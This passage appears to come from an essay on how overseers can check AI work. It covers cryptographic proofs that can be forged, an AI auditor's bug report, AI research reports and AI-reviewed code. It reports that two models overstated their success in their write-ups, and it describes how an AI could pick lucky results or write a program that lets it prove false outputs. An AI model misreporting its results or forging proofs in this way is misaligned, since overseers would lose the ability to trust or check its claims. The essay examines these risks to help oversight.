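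A subtler problem is that the hash function is public, so the prover can use it when choosing what to prove. Cryptographers had known for years that the technique fails for certain artificial protocols. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that it can also fail for a standard protocol that people use in practice, which builds on the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The paper shows how to construct, for any hash function, a computation and an acceptable proof of a false claim about its result.

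Roughly, the computation runs the hash function itself, so it can work out which point the verifier will test and make the false claim look true there. This would fail against a live verifier, who would pick a point that no computation could foresee. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program, there is another program that behaves identically but for which a dishonest prover can "prove" any output. Whether a program is safe therefore depends on how it is written as well as on what it does.

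The attack needs a specially built program and gives no general method for forging proofs about a program that somebody else wrote honestly. It is most worrying when one party both supplies the program and proves its output. An AI system would be in that position if it wrote its own analysis software and attached a cryptographic proof of the results. This is one more reason for the overseer to control which claims get checked.

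More ordinary mistakes also destroy soundness. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor examined OpenVM, software that proves it has run other programs correctly. The proof system was fine, but the fault was in one of OpenVM's libraries, which tests a type of equation that cryptographic software uses to verify signatures and proofs. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking that it was of the permitted kind, so a dishonest prover could make any such equation appear to hold. OpenVM's developers have fixed the library, and as far as Chaliasos and Pham know, everyone building on it has upgraded. A theorem about the protocol would not have revealed the fault, because it describes a verifier that makes every check, and this one omitted part of a check.

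### Research that people can only read

Most of what people want from AI systems comes with no formal proof. A research report, for example, contains both numbers that someone could reproduce and judgements about what those numbers mean.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both overstated their success in their write-ups. Epoch AI could compare their results with the human method, but a reader with only the write-ups would have had to trust the models or repeat the experiments.

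Rerunning experiments is a better check than it may seem. Suppose a model tries 20 useless variations of a method, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement through luck. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will, and the model can report that one without falsifying any numbers. If someone reruns it on fresh data, the improvement will vanish 19 times out of 20. Fresh data serves a similar purpose to the verifier's coin toss, because the prover couldn't have fitted its answer to either. But reruns are expensive, and they can't check everything in a report, such as whether the comparison was fair or the question was worth asking.

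*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a harder test, in which agents worked on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents managed all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. The human veto worked, at least in the sense that competent engineering didn't mislead these judges. But they had already studied the questions, an advantage that an overseer who asks an AI system something new will not have. Two rejections also can't establish how often such experts would accept a bad result, which is the rate that soundness concerns.

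Research lacks, above all, a fixed claim to check. A reviewer can settle the claim "This method raises the score by three points on this test" by rerunning the test. But if the claim is "This is a good answer to the research question", the reviewer has to decide what counts as a good answer after reading the report, which may already have influenced that decision.

### Code that AI writes and helps to review

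Software is an intermediate case, because a reviewer can often prove a fault with one input that triggers it. The OpenVM auditor attached a small working demonstration to its report, and Chaliasos and Pham say that a very quick look was enough to decide that it was worth passing on. People didn't have to trust the auditor about that fault, but they would have to trust it to conclude that the code has no others, because no short demonstration can show that. An auditor that missed a fault would produce the same clean report as one that had nothing to find.

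Many faults can't even be clearly demonstrated. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it is meant to work. (A bug oracle is an automatic test for whether something has gone wrong.) If an online shop lets a customer use the same voucher twice, nothing crashes, so a tool that watches for crashes reports nothing. Whether this is a fault depends on what the shop's owner wanted. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. This method is useful for finding more bugs, but it gives no limit on how many remain.

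When AI systems both write and review code, the reviewer may share the author's misunderstanding of the requirements. If a model thinks the owner wants one voucher per order when the owner meant one per customer, a second copy of the model could well make the same mistake and approve the program.

Part of this problem can be fixed. If someone writes down exactly what a program must do, an AI system can prove in Lean that the program does it, as the Rust kernel's developers showed. They had an unusually good starting point, because a proof checker's job has a precise mathematical definition. The shop's owner would have to think of the rule about vouchers, and every other rule that matters, before a proof could cover them. The work left for people is then much like answering Buzzard's first question.

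The table compares these cases with the conditions behind the ideal verifier's guarantee.

| Case | Fixed claim | Trusted checker | Unpredictable questions | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interactive proof | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Proved |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Yes, and short enough to read | Yes, apart from undiscovered kernel flaws | Not needed, since the kernel reads everything | Zero if the kernel is correct |
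| Classification of finite simple groups in Lean | Yes, but resting on about 5,600 lines of definitions | Same as above | Not needed | Zero for the formal statement, none for its match with the intended one |
| OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code | Yes, in ordinary mathematical language | No, only expert readers | No | None |
| Cryptographic proof with hashed questions | Yes, but the prover may have shaped it | Yes, if the software makes every check | No, the prover can compute them | Depends on assumptions about the hash and the program |
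| AI-written research report | Only for individual measurements | Reruns for measurements, none for conclusions | Only if someone reruns the work on fresh data | None |
| AI-reviewed code without a specification | No | Only for faults that someone can demonstrate | No | None |
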